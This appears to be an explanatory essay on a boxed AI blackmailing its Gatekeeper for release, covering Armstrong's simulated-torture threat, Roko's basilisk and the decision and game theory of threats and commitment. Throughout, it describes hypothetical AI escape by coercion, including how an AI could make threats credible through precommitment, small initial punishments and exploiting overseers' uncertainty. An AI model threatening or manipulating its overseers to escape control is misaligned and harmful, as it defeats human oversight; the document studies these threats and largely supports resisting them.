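# Blackmail by a boxed AI: why a threat may be pointless against a target known to ignore it

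## The boxed AI's threat and the argument for ignoring it

Blackmail by a boxed AI is a problem in AI safety and in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. "Boxing" an AI means running it on a machine with almost no connection to the outside, perhaps only a text screen, so that its makers can question it without giving it power over anything. A person called the Gatekeeper decides whether to let the AI out. An AI trying to get out can use only words, whether arguments, promises or threats. The best-known advice about the threats is to ignore them, on the ground that an AI has no reason to threaten a Gatekeeper it knows will not give in.

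The standard version of the problem comes from Stuart Armstrong, who posted it on LessWrong on 2 February 2010, according to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*. In his version, the AI threatens Dave, the Gatekeeper who decides whether to release it. Unless Dave lets it out, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him inside itself and torture each one for a thousand subjective years. It will start each copy in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, replay his experiences since then, and torture the copy only if it decides against release. The AI then asks, "How certain are you, Dave, that you're really outside the box right now?"

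If the copies cannot tell themselves from the original, Dave cannot rule out that he is a copy and will be tortured if he refuses. Armstrong also asked his readers to suppose that Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy, so he cannot simply dismiss the threat as a lie.

### Always press reset

Many commenters on the post argued that the AI could not do what it threatened. They said that a text terminal carries too little information to copy a mind, that the computer is too small, or that Dave can pull the plug before the first copy is finished. Some of these objections are probably right about any machine of 2010, but they don't resolve the puzzle for an AI that does have the ability.

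Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, gave a different response. He wrote that he always presses the reset button in situations like this, and that he will therefore never find himself in one.

A commenter named Wei Dai pointed out an apparent flaw in this response. The AI could have already simulated the Gatekeeper and tortured the copies, in which case pressing reset quickly would save nobody. Yudkowsky answered that the argument didn't depend on speed. Before making the threat, the AI can simulate the Gatekeeper to find out how he would respond. The simulated Gatekeeper presses reset. An AI that can simulate him well enough can therefore predict that the threat would gain it nothing and get it reset, which is bad for it, so it keeps quiet or tries something else.

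Another commenter argued that if the AI threatens a person who has decided to destroy any AI that threatens him, then either it does not care about its own survival or it cannot really simulate him. In the second case, it is bluffing when it claims to have perfect copies of him.

Yudkowsky's policy is to refuse to release the AI and to press reset. The refusal denies the AI any gain, and the reset adds a loss. Most targets of blackmail can't reset the blackmailer and can only ignore the threat. In those cases, the argument works only if the threat has some other downside for the threatener, such as the effort of carrying it out.

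In the same discussion Yudkowsky proposed a general rule: "I ignore all threats of blackmail, but respond to offers of positive-sum trades". A positive-sum trade leaves both sides better off than if they had never dealt with each other. He thought the rule was obviously correct but admitted that "I am not sure how to derive this answer". A derivation would need parts of two decision theories, "timeless" and "updateless", that nobody had yet worked out. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes a firmer, later statement from him that the decision theories he helped to invent imply that "rational agents ignore blackmail threats (and meta-blackmail threats and so on)". But *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post largely sympathetic to him, lists correct decision-making as an open question in philosophy and computer science, and the formal treatment of precommitment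 as an important part of that question. The rule therefore started as a strong intuition without a proof, and it is safer to examine its assumptions than to rely on its supporters' confidence.

### Threats, policies and predictions

A threat here means an announced or implied plan to harm the target unless it complies, where carrying out the plan would also leave the threatener worse off. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and care only about money. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and would cost her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

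If Bob pays, Alice ends with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. If he refuses and she doesn't press it, both keep their $10,000. So once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing. Had she known beforehand that he would refuse, she could have seen that she couldn't end with more than $10,000.

A warning, unlike a threat, states what the speaker already has reason to do. Suppose someone else has already offered Alice $2,000 to ruin Bob. She would then press the button for the money, even if she knew Bob would never give in. The line between threats and offers is harder to draw because it depends on what each side would or should have done by default, as the discussion of *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* shows.

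Alice might also make a commitment, which means binding herself in advance to an act she might later prefer not to do. For example, she could wire the button to a timer that only Bob's payment stops. Bob, for his part, can adopt a policy, a rule that fixes what an agent does for each thing it might observe. "Press reset whenever the AI threatens me, and otherwise carry on" is a policy, while pressing reset this afternoon is a single act. The argument for ignoring threats is about policies. A single refusal may be very bad for Dave, but the policy benefits him through the threats that an AI considered and dropped, which he never sees.

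The AI in Yudkowsky's reply changes its plans because of what it predicts Dave would do, before either of them has sent a message. If prediction can deter a threat without contact, it might also convey one. An agent could work out that a distant or future agent would punish it for some choice, and comply with a demand that nobody ever sent. This is acausal blackmail, in which each side predicts the other's reasoning and neither needs causal contact with the other.

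Decision theorists disagree about how much weight an agent should give to such predictions. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act that causes the best expected outcome, given what has already happened. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the act with the best expected outcome when the act itself is treated as evidence about the world. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, it chooses the best output for its decision procedure, including that output's effects through everyone who predicts the procedure.

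An FDT agent facing a blackmailer who predicts well can refuse because agents who refuse attract fewer threats. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds this absurd. He imagines a person who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. "Of course you should pay!" he writes. His complaint is fair because that person has already received the threat and can no longer prevent it. Yudkowsky's reply to Armstrong does not settle the matter, because it mostly describes an AI that makes no threat, while Schwarz is asking what to do after a threat has been made.

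### What the argument assumes

Spelled out, the argument for ignoring threats has four premises.

1. The target has settled its policy, and will refuse whatever it hears.
2. The threatener knows this.
3. Punishing a refusal costs the threatener something, and brings it nothing else it wants.
4. Nobody else is watching whose behaviour the punishment might change.

A threatener in this position can foresee that the target will refuse, and that it will then have to either punish at a loss or back down and gain nothing. Staying silent is at least as good as making the threat and backing down, and better if making the threat takes any time or effort. Each premise of this argument can fail, but if they all hold, a threatener that weighs consequences makes no threat, and the target, called a known refuser, never suffers for its policy.

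Writing "I always press reset" on a web forum is easier than doing it under pressure, and Armstrong's Dave starts to sweat before the AI has finished speaking. If there is some chance that the target will give in, the AI may still find the threat worth trying. Another commenter described a blackmailer that had already bound itself to threaten everyone, whatever they had resolved. It would go ahead even against a target that refused, leaving both sides worse off. The side that makes its commitment known first seems to have the advantage, and that could be the blackmailer.

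**Knowledge of the policy.** A threatener may be wrong about its target. One participant in the LessWrong discussion asked what to do about an AI that mistakenly expected its target to yield, or that thought refusal was slightly less than certain and the threat worth trying. The reply was that the target could ignore the AI or retaliate out of spite. Neither response undoes the AI's mistake, and a target who refuses may still suffer the full harm.

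Something similar happens in ordinary life. In a comment on *Blackmail, continued*, another LessWrong post, someone who works with elderly patients says relatives quite commonly threaten time-consuming complaints or bad press in the local newspaper to get special treatment for a fairly healthy grandfather. If the relatives cannot tell in advance which staff will give way, they may as well threaten everyone, so being firm does not spare a member of staff from threats.

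Imagine an AI that tortures simulated people because it likes to, and then offers to stop in exchange for something. It would have done the harm anyway, so under Yudkowsky's rule its offer is a trade, and the target should consider it. A participant in the discussion drew this conclusion. The reply was that it is correct but "reaches into the arbitrary past", since an agent might have decided long ago to enjoy something in order to have better material for blackmail. On this view, an AI that cultivated a taste for torture to use in bargaining is still a blackmailer. The distinction seems right in principle, but a Gatekeeper at a terminal has no obvious way to check how the AI acquired its tastes. Carrying out a threat might also use some of the AI's resources, but very few if it has computing power to spare.

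The argument for ignoring the threat assumes that it has no audience. *Blackmail, continued* contains the clearest case against this assumption. A prosecutor threatens many people at once, including some updateless agents, who act on the policy that looked best before their observations came in. These agents resist, and the prosecutor punishes them as hard as possible to frighten the rest. This would be futile if everyone were perfectly rational and could read everyone else's mind, because the others would see that the updateless agents' fate had no bearing on their own choices. The prosecutor would then leave the updateless agents alone. Real onlookers don't meet those conditions, and the post concludes that even a perfect updateless agent seemingly must sometimes give in.

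That conclusion may be too quick, because a refuser who gives in also teaches the prosecutor that severity works. But the point about audiences holds, since harming one Gatekeeper who refuses can still help the AI if it frightens the Gatekeeper on the next shift. A reset that ends the AI removes most of that motive, but perhaps not all, because, as another commenter noted, other AIs with the same goals might carry out the punishment on its behalf.

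### Spoken threats, simulated copies and an AI that does not exist

How well the four premises hold depends a good deal on the kind of threat.

In the simplest kind of threat, the AI tells the Gatekeeper that if it ever escapes by some other route, it will use the computing power it gains to torture him. As a commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out, it needs no copies of him to do this. Like a human blackmailer trying his luck, the AI can make the threat without understanding the Gatekeeper or knowing whether he will yield, so there is little support for the premise that the threatener knows the target's policy. The Gatekeeper's main protection is that he can press the reset button now, before the AI can carry out the threat.

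To make Dave seriously doubt that he is the original, the AI needs simulated copies accurate enough to share his experience. By running copies that accurate, it will also learn what Dave does when it threatens him. So if Dave has good reason to fear the AI's threat, the AI probably knows whether he is a refuser. This is why the reset reply suits Armstrong's scenario better than it suits most blackmail.

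The AI could still threaten to simulate many people who closely resemble the Gatekeeper but do not press reset. Yudkowsky's refusal does not protect them, and he may care what happens to them. However, several commenters doubted that the AI would ever run the torture. Once Dave has walked away, simulating a thousand years of it would use processing time that the AI could spend planning its next attempt. And since the AI cannot prove to Dave that the copies exist, pretending to have made them works about as well as making them. The first doubt does not apply to Wei Dai's version, because there the AI acts on its simulation before the real Dave has decided anything.

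In the last kind of case, the threatener does not exist yet, so nobody states the threat. A person imagines a future AI, reasons that it would punish those who had thought of it and failed to help bring it about, and feels pressure to help. This is Roko's basilisk, named after the LessWrong user who proposed it. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, other users promptly rejected his argument, and Roko himself had offered it as a reason against building such an AI.

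The obvious problem with the threat is that punishment would use resources without changing whether the person helped, which is already settled by the time the AI exists. LessWrong's wiki entry, *Roko's basilisk*, concludes that the AI would by default see the punishment as a waste of resources. An explanatory post on the same site, *Roko's Basilisk*, makes the point using causal decision theory (CDT), under which an agent considers only what its acts will cause and so has no incentive to follow through on a threat about the past.

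The wiki entry grants that some decision procedures can carry out acausal threats and promises, using the same methods that let two agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. But to blackmail an agent that uses such a procedure, the threatener would also need a great deal of shared information and trust with its target, and neither seems to exist between a person today and an AI that nobody has built. The future AI must have a good idea of what the person would do, and the person must be able to predict the AI in enough detail to know what it demands and whether it would really punish.

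A boxed AI could still present the basilisk's argument directly to the person guarding it. One commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* recalled that this had worked at least once, in a role-playing game where one person plays the AI and another the Gatekeeper. This is hearsay, without names or a transcript. The commenter explained that an unprepared person might panic on first hearing the argument and open the box, and suggested learning the argument beforehand. For a Gatekeeper, that would mean settling on a policy before the conversation starts.

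## When making a threat pays

A Gatekeeper who has decided to refuse is safe only if the AI would lose by threatening him. That depends on four quantities: what the threatener gains if the target yields (g), what it loses by punishing a refusal (k), what it loses by making the threat (c), and the chance that the target yields (q).

### The break-even chance

Suppose that the threatener punishes every refusal and leaves alone any target who yields. It pays c in either case. With probability q it then gains g, and with probability 1 − q it pays k, so on average it can expect

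q·g − (1 − q)·k − c.

If it stays silent, it gets zero. The threat therefore pays only if this sum is above zero, which happens when

q > (k + c) / (g + k).

An AI might value its release at 100, lose 1 by making the threat, and lose another 20 by punishing a Gatekeeper who refuses. It would then break even if q, the chance that the Gatekeeper yields, were 21/120, or 17.5%. It would gain 99 if the Gatekeeper were certain to yield, but lose 21 against a known refuser, for whom q is zero.

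The q in the formula is the threatener's own estimate, so a target's firmness lowers q only if the threatener can detect it. Suppose twenty out of a hundred Gatekeepers would give in, but the AI cannot tell which. If it threatens all of them, it gains 2,000 from the twenty, loses 1,600 by punishing the other eighty and 100 by making the threats, and ends 300 ahead. If it could identify the twenty, it would threaten only them and end 1,980 ahead, and the other eighty would escape punishment.

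Changing one number at a time gives a sense of which ones matter.

| Case | Break-even chance of yielding | Result against a known refuser |
|---|---|---|
| g = 100, k = 20, c = 1 | 17.5% | −21 |
| Larger prize (g = 1,000) | 2.1% | −21 |
| Costlier punishment (k = 200) | 67% | −201 |
| Costlier threat (c = 10) | 25% | −30 |
| Free punishment (k = 0) | 1% | −1 |
| Bluff: refusals go unpunished | 1% | −1 |

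The larger prize is probably the most worrying case for a boxed AI, because release might be worth far more to it than anything it gives up to make a threat. With g at 1,000, a threat is still worthwhile when the AI believes the Gatekeeper is 97% certain to refuse. To deter it, he would have to convince it that he was about 98% certain to refuse.

If the threatener loses nothing by punishing the target, the break-even chance falls to 1%, because the threatener risks only what it loses by making the threat. If it loses nothing by making the threat either, threatening a target known to refuse leaves it no better or worse off.

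A threatener that likes punishing is worse still, because refusing cannot protect the target from it. Suppose it gains 5 from punishing instead of losing by it. It ends 4 ahead if it threatens a known refuser and then punishes him, and 5 ahead if it punishes him without threatening him first, so it may well skip the threat and do the harm.

### Bluffs and backward induction

A bluffer never incurs k, so it needs only q·g to exceed c. In the running example, a 1% chance of success is enough. Ignoring the AI doesn't change that figure, but the Gatekeeper can raise it by penalizing the AI whenever it threatens him. If he presses reset and the AI values its survival at 50, the AI loses 51 when a bluff fails, and the break-even chance rises to 34%.

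So far q has been a fixed number, but a target who understands the threatener's incentives can work out whether it is bluffing. The usual method is backward induction, which starts from the last decision in a game and reasons back to the first. Suppose the AI has made its threat, and the Gatekeeper has refused and cannot reset it. The AI's total loss is 1, from making the threat, if it stops there, and 21 if it punishes him. An AI that cares only about these losses will stop. The Gatekeeper can foresee this, so he refuses. The AI can foresee his refusal, so it makes no threat.

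The threat still works if the AI plans to punish any refusal and the Gatekeeper, expecting this, plans to yield. Neither can do better by changing plans alone, so the plans form a Nash equilibrium. But the AI loses nothing by this plan only because it never has to carry it out, and it would drop the plan if the Gatekeeper refused. Game theorists call such a threat "not credible". It fails a stricter standard that the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires every plan to be the best available at each point in the game, including points that the players never expect to reach.

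If this reasoning always worked, the Gatekeeper would not need a reputation for refusing, because even someone with no policy on threats could call the bluff. The known-refuser argument therefore matters most against threateners that would, or might, carry out the punishment.

People often cannot tell which kind of threat they are facing. Daniel Ellsberg, the economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, lectured on this problem in Boston in March 1959. *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, by the mathematician Bill Casselman, retells one of his cases, a bank robbery in New York the previous December. A "little old lady" put a glass of colourless liquid on the ledge and passed the teller a note saying that the glass held acid, that she would throw it in his face, and that two men with her would shoot somebody. The teller gave her $3,420.

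The teller should have refused, by backward induction. Throwing the acid would have brought the robber only a longer prison sentence, so her best move after a refusal was to walk out and try another bank. According to InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), a reprint of a column by the economist Tim Harford, the police arrested her during a second robbery and found that her glass held tap water, but the teller could not have known that. Harford also points out that the money was not the teller's, and that robbing banks was itself some evidence that the grandmother didn't reason like other people.

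### How likely punishment has to seem

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the published version of the lecture, analyses cases like the teller's as a game in which the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can then accept the result or punish. Complying becomes the better choice for the victim once punishment is likely enough. Ellsberg called this threshold probability the critical risk.

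On Casselman's simple scale, a victim who resists loses nothing if no punishment follows and 100 points if it does, while a victim who complies always loses 20. If p is the chance of punishment, the average loss from resisting is 100p, which exceeds 20 when p is above 1/5. The critical risk is therefore 20%. The threatener only has to make the victim think that the chance of punishment is higher than this, not that punishment is certain.

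Ellsberg used the same measure for nuclear war. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) defines the critical risk as the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking first and waiting. Ellsberg worried that if this probability was low, even highly ambiguous signs of an attack could make striking first look sensible. A blackmailer would want a target with a low critical risk, because such a target will give in on weak evidence.

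A threatener can lower the critical risk by asking for less. If the teller had lost only 2 by complying, instead of 20, because the money was the bank's, then a 2% chance of acid in the face would have been enough. But a smaller demand also brings the threatener a smaller gain. Halving g to 50 in the running example raises the break-even chance of yielding from 17.5% to 30%. The threatener has to weigh these two effects, and it may do better with a request that the target hardly minds granting. For example, a boxed AI might ask for a slightly faster connection before it asks for release.

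All of this assumes that complying makes the target safe. If the target thinks there is a 30% chance of punishment even after he complies, then he loses 20 plus an expected 30 by complying, and he should resist unless the chance of punishment after a refusal is above 50%. So a threatener must also convince the target that it won't punish him if he complies. An AI with a reputation for cruelty might convince people that it would punish a refusal and still fail, because nobody would trust it to spare them if they complied.

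### How commitment restores the threat

To be believed, a threatener has to deal with the last step of the backward induction, where punishing the target only leaves the threatener worse off. Thomas Schelling (1980) explains in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the threatener has no incentive to carry out the threat, either before the event or after it. But it does have an incentive to bind itself to do so if it expects the threat to succeed, since "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". Making punishment more certain to follow a refusal also makes it less likely that anyone will have to carry it out.

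Most of Schelling's examples involve giving up a choice. A driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other driver, seeing this, has to give way. A man carries explosives in such a way that anyone who attacks him will obviously die too. In each case the other side knows it has the last chance to avoid disaster, so losing an option can be a strength, though it is usually a weakness.

Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, as Schelling's driver does. It can put up a forfeit that it will lose if it backs down. With a forfeit of 30 in the running example, the AI loses 30 if it backs down after a refusal and only 20 if it punishes, so it now prefers to punish. It can leave the victim unsure whether punishing would be rational, for instance by hiding how much it would lose by doing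 so. Finally, it can appear irrational, and Ellsberg, with Hitler in mind, added that being irrational works too. Schelling similarly remarks that a person can pretend to want revenge badly enough to accept the loss it would bring him, but that this is probably easiest for people who really are vengeful.

Commitment has a price, because a committed threatener must pay for every refusal. Suppose that 5% of targets give in to an AI that might be bluffing. An AI that never punishes then expects 5 − 1 = 4 from each threat. If it binds itself to punish, it expects 120q − 21, which is more than 4 only when q is above 20.8%. Binding itself is therefore worthwhile if it raises the share of targets who yield from 5% to more than about 21%. Against known refusers it changes nothing except the size of the loss, which goes from 1 to 21. (An agent might still bind itself to punish whatever the target's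 policy is, in the hope of changing which policies targets adopt.)

Real commitments are also harder to make than the examples suggest. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of binding themselves. A forfeit held by a third party works only if the target cannot draw that party into the bargaining and get the forfeit waived. Any loophole that the target can see weakens the threat, because both sides will want to use it after a refusal. Even a sincere threat may not bind the threatener. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observes that nations have made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the moment came. An AI could try to bind itself by writing a program that punishes automatically, but the Gatekeeper would need to verify that the program existed and that the AI could not switch it off, and he may not be able to check either.

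The target can use commitment too. Schelling notes that some trucks carry signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, and that police officers carry numbered tickets that they cannot erase. An officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to a driver can no longer give in to the driver. After the robberies of the 1950s, banks similarly installed locks and alarms that their staff could not override. Threatening someone who cannot comply is a waste of effort, even if that person is easily frightened.

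Cutting off communication can have the same effect, because a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer he can't find. Schelling suggests that the law could immediately confine a kidnapped person's friends and relatives so that nobody is available to pay a ransom, though he concedes that this may be impractical.

A target's obstinacy or unreachability does not deter a threatener that has already committed itself, and both sides lose. Schelling writes, "The time to show disbelief or obstinacy is before the threat is made." He thought genuine obstinacy or simple disbelief might be the best protection, because it is more convincing than an imitation. It can still fail if the threatener does not notice it in time.

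### The chain-store paradox

A threatener that expects to make many threats has another motive to punish, because punishing this target might make the next one comply. Schelling gives the example of an insurance company, which can threaten to go to court more effectively than a private citizen because it has to think of its reputation in later accidents. A lawsuit may therefore be worth bringing even if it costs the company more than it recovers.

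Backward induction appears to rule out this motive, even though it seems obvious. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) made the difficulty famous with a story about a company that has branches in twenty towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, it earns 1 and the chain earns 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them nothing.

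The chain would earn more by fighting the first few entrants if that frightened off the others. If it fought three and the remaining seventeen stayed out, it would earn 85, against 40 from sharing the market in every town. But by the twentieth town the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it shares the market, and the last competitor, knowing this, enters whatever happened before. The nineteenth competitor can then see that a price war in its town would not influence the twentieth, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every competitor enters and the chain never fights.

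Few people believe that a real chain would behave like this, or that a real competitor would count on it after watching three price wars. Selten called the disagreement between plausible behaviour and game theory "disturbing", and concluded that explaining how people act in such games seems to require a theory of limited rationality. In 1981, Rosenthal proposed a smaller change, in which players assign probabilities to each later choice, as they would to any other uncertain event, and reason backwards from those. A competitor who thinks the chain might fight again, for whatever reason, has a reason to stay out.

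### A small doubt about the threatener

In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that fully rational players can behave as the deterrence story predicts if they are slightly unsure whom they are facing. Suppose there is a small chance that the chain is "tough" and always fights, perhaps because its owner enjoys price wars or has made a commitment nobody else can see. An ordinary chain can then profit by behaving like a tough one.

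Kreps and Wilson's argument is easiest to follow starting from the last town, using Selten's payoffs. There, an ordinary chain shares the market if the competitor enters. The competitor earns 1 by staying out, 2 by entering against an ordinary chain, and 0 by entering against a tough one. It therefore stays out only if it thinks the chain is more than 50% likely to be tough.

In the town before that, an ordinary chain has something to gain by fighting. The price war costs it the 2 it would have earned from sharing, but scaring off the last competitor earns it 5 there instead of 2. It cannot fight every time, because a price war would then be no evidence of toughness and the last competitor would ignore it. In equilibrium, it fights at a rate that leads a competitor who has seen one price war to put the chance of a tough chain at 50%. Half of all price wars in that town therefore come from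 tough chains, so the total chance of a price war is double the chance that the chain is tough. If the chance that the chain is tough is above 25%, the competitor in the nineteenth town expects a price war to be more likely than not and stays out.

One town earlier the figure is 12.5%, and it halves with each town before that. With all twenty towns ahead, a chance of about one in a million that the chain is tough is enough to deter the first competitor. If competitors think there is a 1% chance that the chain is tough, the first fourteen stay out and the chain risks entry only in the last six towns. It earns 70 from the first fourteen without fighting anyone. Milgrom and Roberts reached much the same conclusion from a related model, in which fighting early entrants can be rational because it builds a reputation that deters later ones.

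A boxed AI might benefit from a similar doubt. Its overseers would find it hard to rule out a one-in-a-million chance that it punishes for its own reasons, and an AI that doesn't care about punishing could exploit their uncertainty. But the models apply only to a long series of encounters in which each target knows what happened to the earlier ones. If an AI faces only one Gatekeeper, once, and he will erase it for threatening him, it has no later targets to influence.

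### Who is watching

Suppose, in the running example, that the AI will later threaten five other Gatekeepers, and that seeing a known refuser punished makes each of them five percentage points more likely to yield. When a target yields, the AI gains 100 and avoids the 20 it would lose by punishing him. The increased chance of yielding is therefore worth 6 to the AI per Gatekeeper, or 30 in total. The AI loses 21 by threatening and punishing the refuser, so it ends 9 ahead even though it never expected him to give in. With only three onlookers, it would lose 3 overall. This is why the prosecutor in *Blackmail, continued* can have a reason to punish people who are certain to resist.

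Carrying out a threat in front of an audience makes the threatener's later threats more credible, but *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that it can also make other people less willing to cooperate with the threatener. If each of the five onlookers responded by ending ordinary dealings worth 2 to the AI, its gain of 9 would become a loss of 1. An AI that depends on its overseers' goodwill for computing time, or for its continued existence, could lose far more.

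Bluffing gets harder when many people are watching. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (1999), the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein considers police threats to shoot fleeing suspects. She argues that a single bluff may deter someone, but a large-scale practice of insincere threats would soon stop working because people would see through them. A threatener with a public record must therefore punish some of those who refuse or lose its credibility.

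The AI can reduce its losses from carrying out threats by starting with small ones. Schelling suggests dividing a large threat into a series of smaller ones, so that the threatener can carry out the first few to show the target that it will carry out the rest. An AI that would hesitate to lose 20 on a single punishment might readily lose 2 on the first of ten.

Either side can build a reputation only if the right people can see what it does. Schelling observes that both the initial offer and the final outcome have to be known, and that a party without a public of its own may try to exclude the other side's. The side with more bargains still to come has the advantage. A union that negotiates with many companies has reason to accept a costly strike to protect its reputation, while a company that has one plant and deals with no other union has no comparable reputation to protect. A Gatekeeper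 who will guard one AI for one afternoon is like that company, while the laboratory that employs him, and will employ others after him, is more like the union.

A target's reputation for refusing works the same way in reverse. When other threateners learn that the target refused, they lower their estimate of q, the probability that it gives in. When they learn that it gave in, they raise their estimate. A target that would prefer to give in now may therefore refuse to discourage later threats, just as an ordinary chain store may start a price war it would prefer to avoid.

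A victim who expects further demands has less reason to pay the first time, which likewise discourages the blackmailer. *Threats and criminal deterrence in several dimensions*, a law article, therefore recommends keeping the penalty low for repeating a threat against someone who has already submitted, so that victims will not trust the offender to stop. The article advises caution in applying this idea, which is sensible because victims who pay anyway would be worse off.

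The larger the prize, the stronger the target's reputation for refusing must be. In the running example, threateners give up once they believe that the target refuses more than 82.5% of the time. This threshold rises to about 98% with a prize of 1,000 and 99.8% with a prize of 10,000. With the largest prize, a single known concession in several hundred threats could be enough to make another threat worth trying.

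## Whether to yield once the threat has been made

A Gatekeeper who has just received a threat has two losses to compare: what he loses by yielding (d), and the harm he suffers if the AI punishes him for refusing (h). If d is larger than h, he should refuse. Suppose he counts the AI's release as a loss of 1,000 and the worst punishment it can inflict as a loss of 200. Refusing then leaves him at least 800 better off than yielding, whatever the AI predicted about him and whether or not it is bluffing. Agents following CDT, EDT and FDT would all agree. (An FDT agent might make an exception for a perverse threatener that goes after refusers and leaves yielders alone.)

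Anyone who thinks a freed AI would probably kill everybody is in this easy position, since no harm to one person comes close to that. But d depends on what the Gatekeeper believes and whose losses he counts. The bank teller in Ellsberg's example gave away the bank's money, and a Gatekeeper who thinks the AI is harmless may see releasing it as little more than breaking the rules. Armstrong's AI instead raises h, by threatening enough torture to exceed any d Dave has in mind.

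When h is larger than d, the three theories can give different advice.

### A blackmailer who predicts the answer

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrate the disagreement with a case they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her target. She has written a program that, once started, will publish it unless he pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, and publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She predicts the target perfectly and starts the program only if she predicts that he will pay. When it starts, he receives a letter demanding the money.

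The program is a commitment of the kind Schelling described. With it in place, she gains 1,000 if he yields and loses 1,000,000 if he refuses, so the threat is worth making only if she is more than 99.9% sure he will yield.

When the letter arrives, the program is already running. A CDT agent therefore expects to lose $1,000 if he pays and $1,000,000 if he refuses, so he pays.

An EDT agent also pays, though this is less obvious because EDT agents usually take account of predictions. In Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. An EDT agent leaves the second box because doing so is good evidence that the closed box is full. But the target of Mechanical Blackmail already knows the blackmailer's prediction from the letter, so refusing gives him no new evidence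 about it. Given the letter, he too expects to lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing.

The blackmailer can foresee this reasoning, so she can safely threaten both agents. Before she made her prediction, both would have paid for a way to commit themselves to refusing.

An FDT agent expects any accurate prediction of his decision procedure to match the procedure's actual output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, which both give 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048 although neither affects the other. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence". *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) relies on the same idea in a later statement of the theory.

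Written as rules for choosing an act *a* after the letter arrives, the three theories look very similar:

- EDT: maximise E(V | letter, act = *a*)
- CDT: maximise E(V | letter, do(act = *a*))
- FDT: maximise E(V | do(FDT(letter) = *a*))

V measures how well things turn out for the agent, and E is the average he expects. The "do" marks an imagined intervention, in which the agent sets one thing and changes only what depends on it. A CDT agent intervenes on his act, while an FDT agent intervenes on what his procedure outputs given the letter as input, and lets the blackmailer's prediction change to match. The FDT agent uses the letter only as that input and does not hold its arrival fixed.

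He therefore compares two hypothetical worlds. In one, his procedure outputs "pay", so the blackmailer predicts payment and starts the program, and he loses $1,000. In the other, it outputs "refuse", so she predicts refusal and never starts the program, and he loses nothing. The second world is better, so he refuses, and a blackmailer who understands how he reasons will not blackmail him.

The same comparison can also lead an FDT agent to pay, so refusing blackmail is not mere stubbornness. In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds the agent dying in the desert and offers to take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a CDT or EDT agent would see nothing to gain by paying. He knows this in advance, so he cannot honestly promise to pay, and she will almost certainly leave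 him to die. An FDT agent pays, because if his procedure output "don't pay", the driver would probably have left him in the desert.

### How good the prediction has to be

Real blackmailers make mistakes. If this one starts her program against someone who will refuse, they each lose $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if mistakes are rare enough, an FDT agent should still refuse, even after he has received the letter and knows that she has made one, because "it's advantageous to be the kind of agent that makes such decisions". It is disputed whether such a refusal is rational, but we can calculate whether it is part of a good policy.

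Let r be the chance that a target who would yield receives the threat, and let e be the chance that a target who would refuse receives it anyway. Assume that the threatener punishes every refusal and spares everyone who yields. A policy of yielding then costs r·d on average, and a policy of refusing costs e·h. Refusing is the better policy when

e·h < r·d.

Dividing both sides by r·h gives e/r < d/h. The larger the punishment is compared with the demand, the more the threatener must favour targeting yielders over refusers for refusing to be worthwhile.

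In Mechanical Blackmail, every yielder receives the letter, so r is 1, and d/h is 1,000/1,000,000. Refusing is better as long as e is below 0.1%. In Yudkowsky and Soares's first example, the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting payment. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 demanded, so the FDT agent refuses. They say that he pays if the chance of error is 0.011%, which looks like a slip for 0.11%. Refusing would cost only $110 on average at 0.011%, so he should still refuse, but it would cost $1,100 at 0.11%.

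Now take a Gatekeeper who would lose 50 by releasing the AI and 200 if it punished him. If the AI threatens everyone who would yield, he should refuse as long as it threatens fewer than 25% of refusers. Other values of e and r give these results:

| Share of refusers who receive the threat (e) | Share of yielders who receive it (r) | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
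| 10% | 100% | 20 | 50 |
| 25% | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 40% | 100% | 80 | 50 |
| 10% | 30% | 20 | 15 |
| 100% | 100% | 200 | 50 |

When e is 10%, refusing is better if the AI threatens every yielder but worse if it threatens only 30% of them, because a reputation for yielding does little harm when the AI leaves most yielders alone. If the AI threatens everybody, refusing doesn't prevent any threats, so an FDT agent yields, as a CDT agent does.

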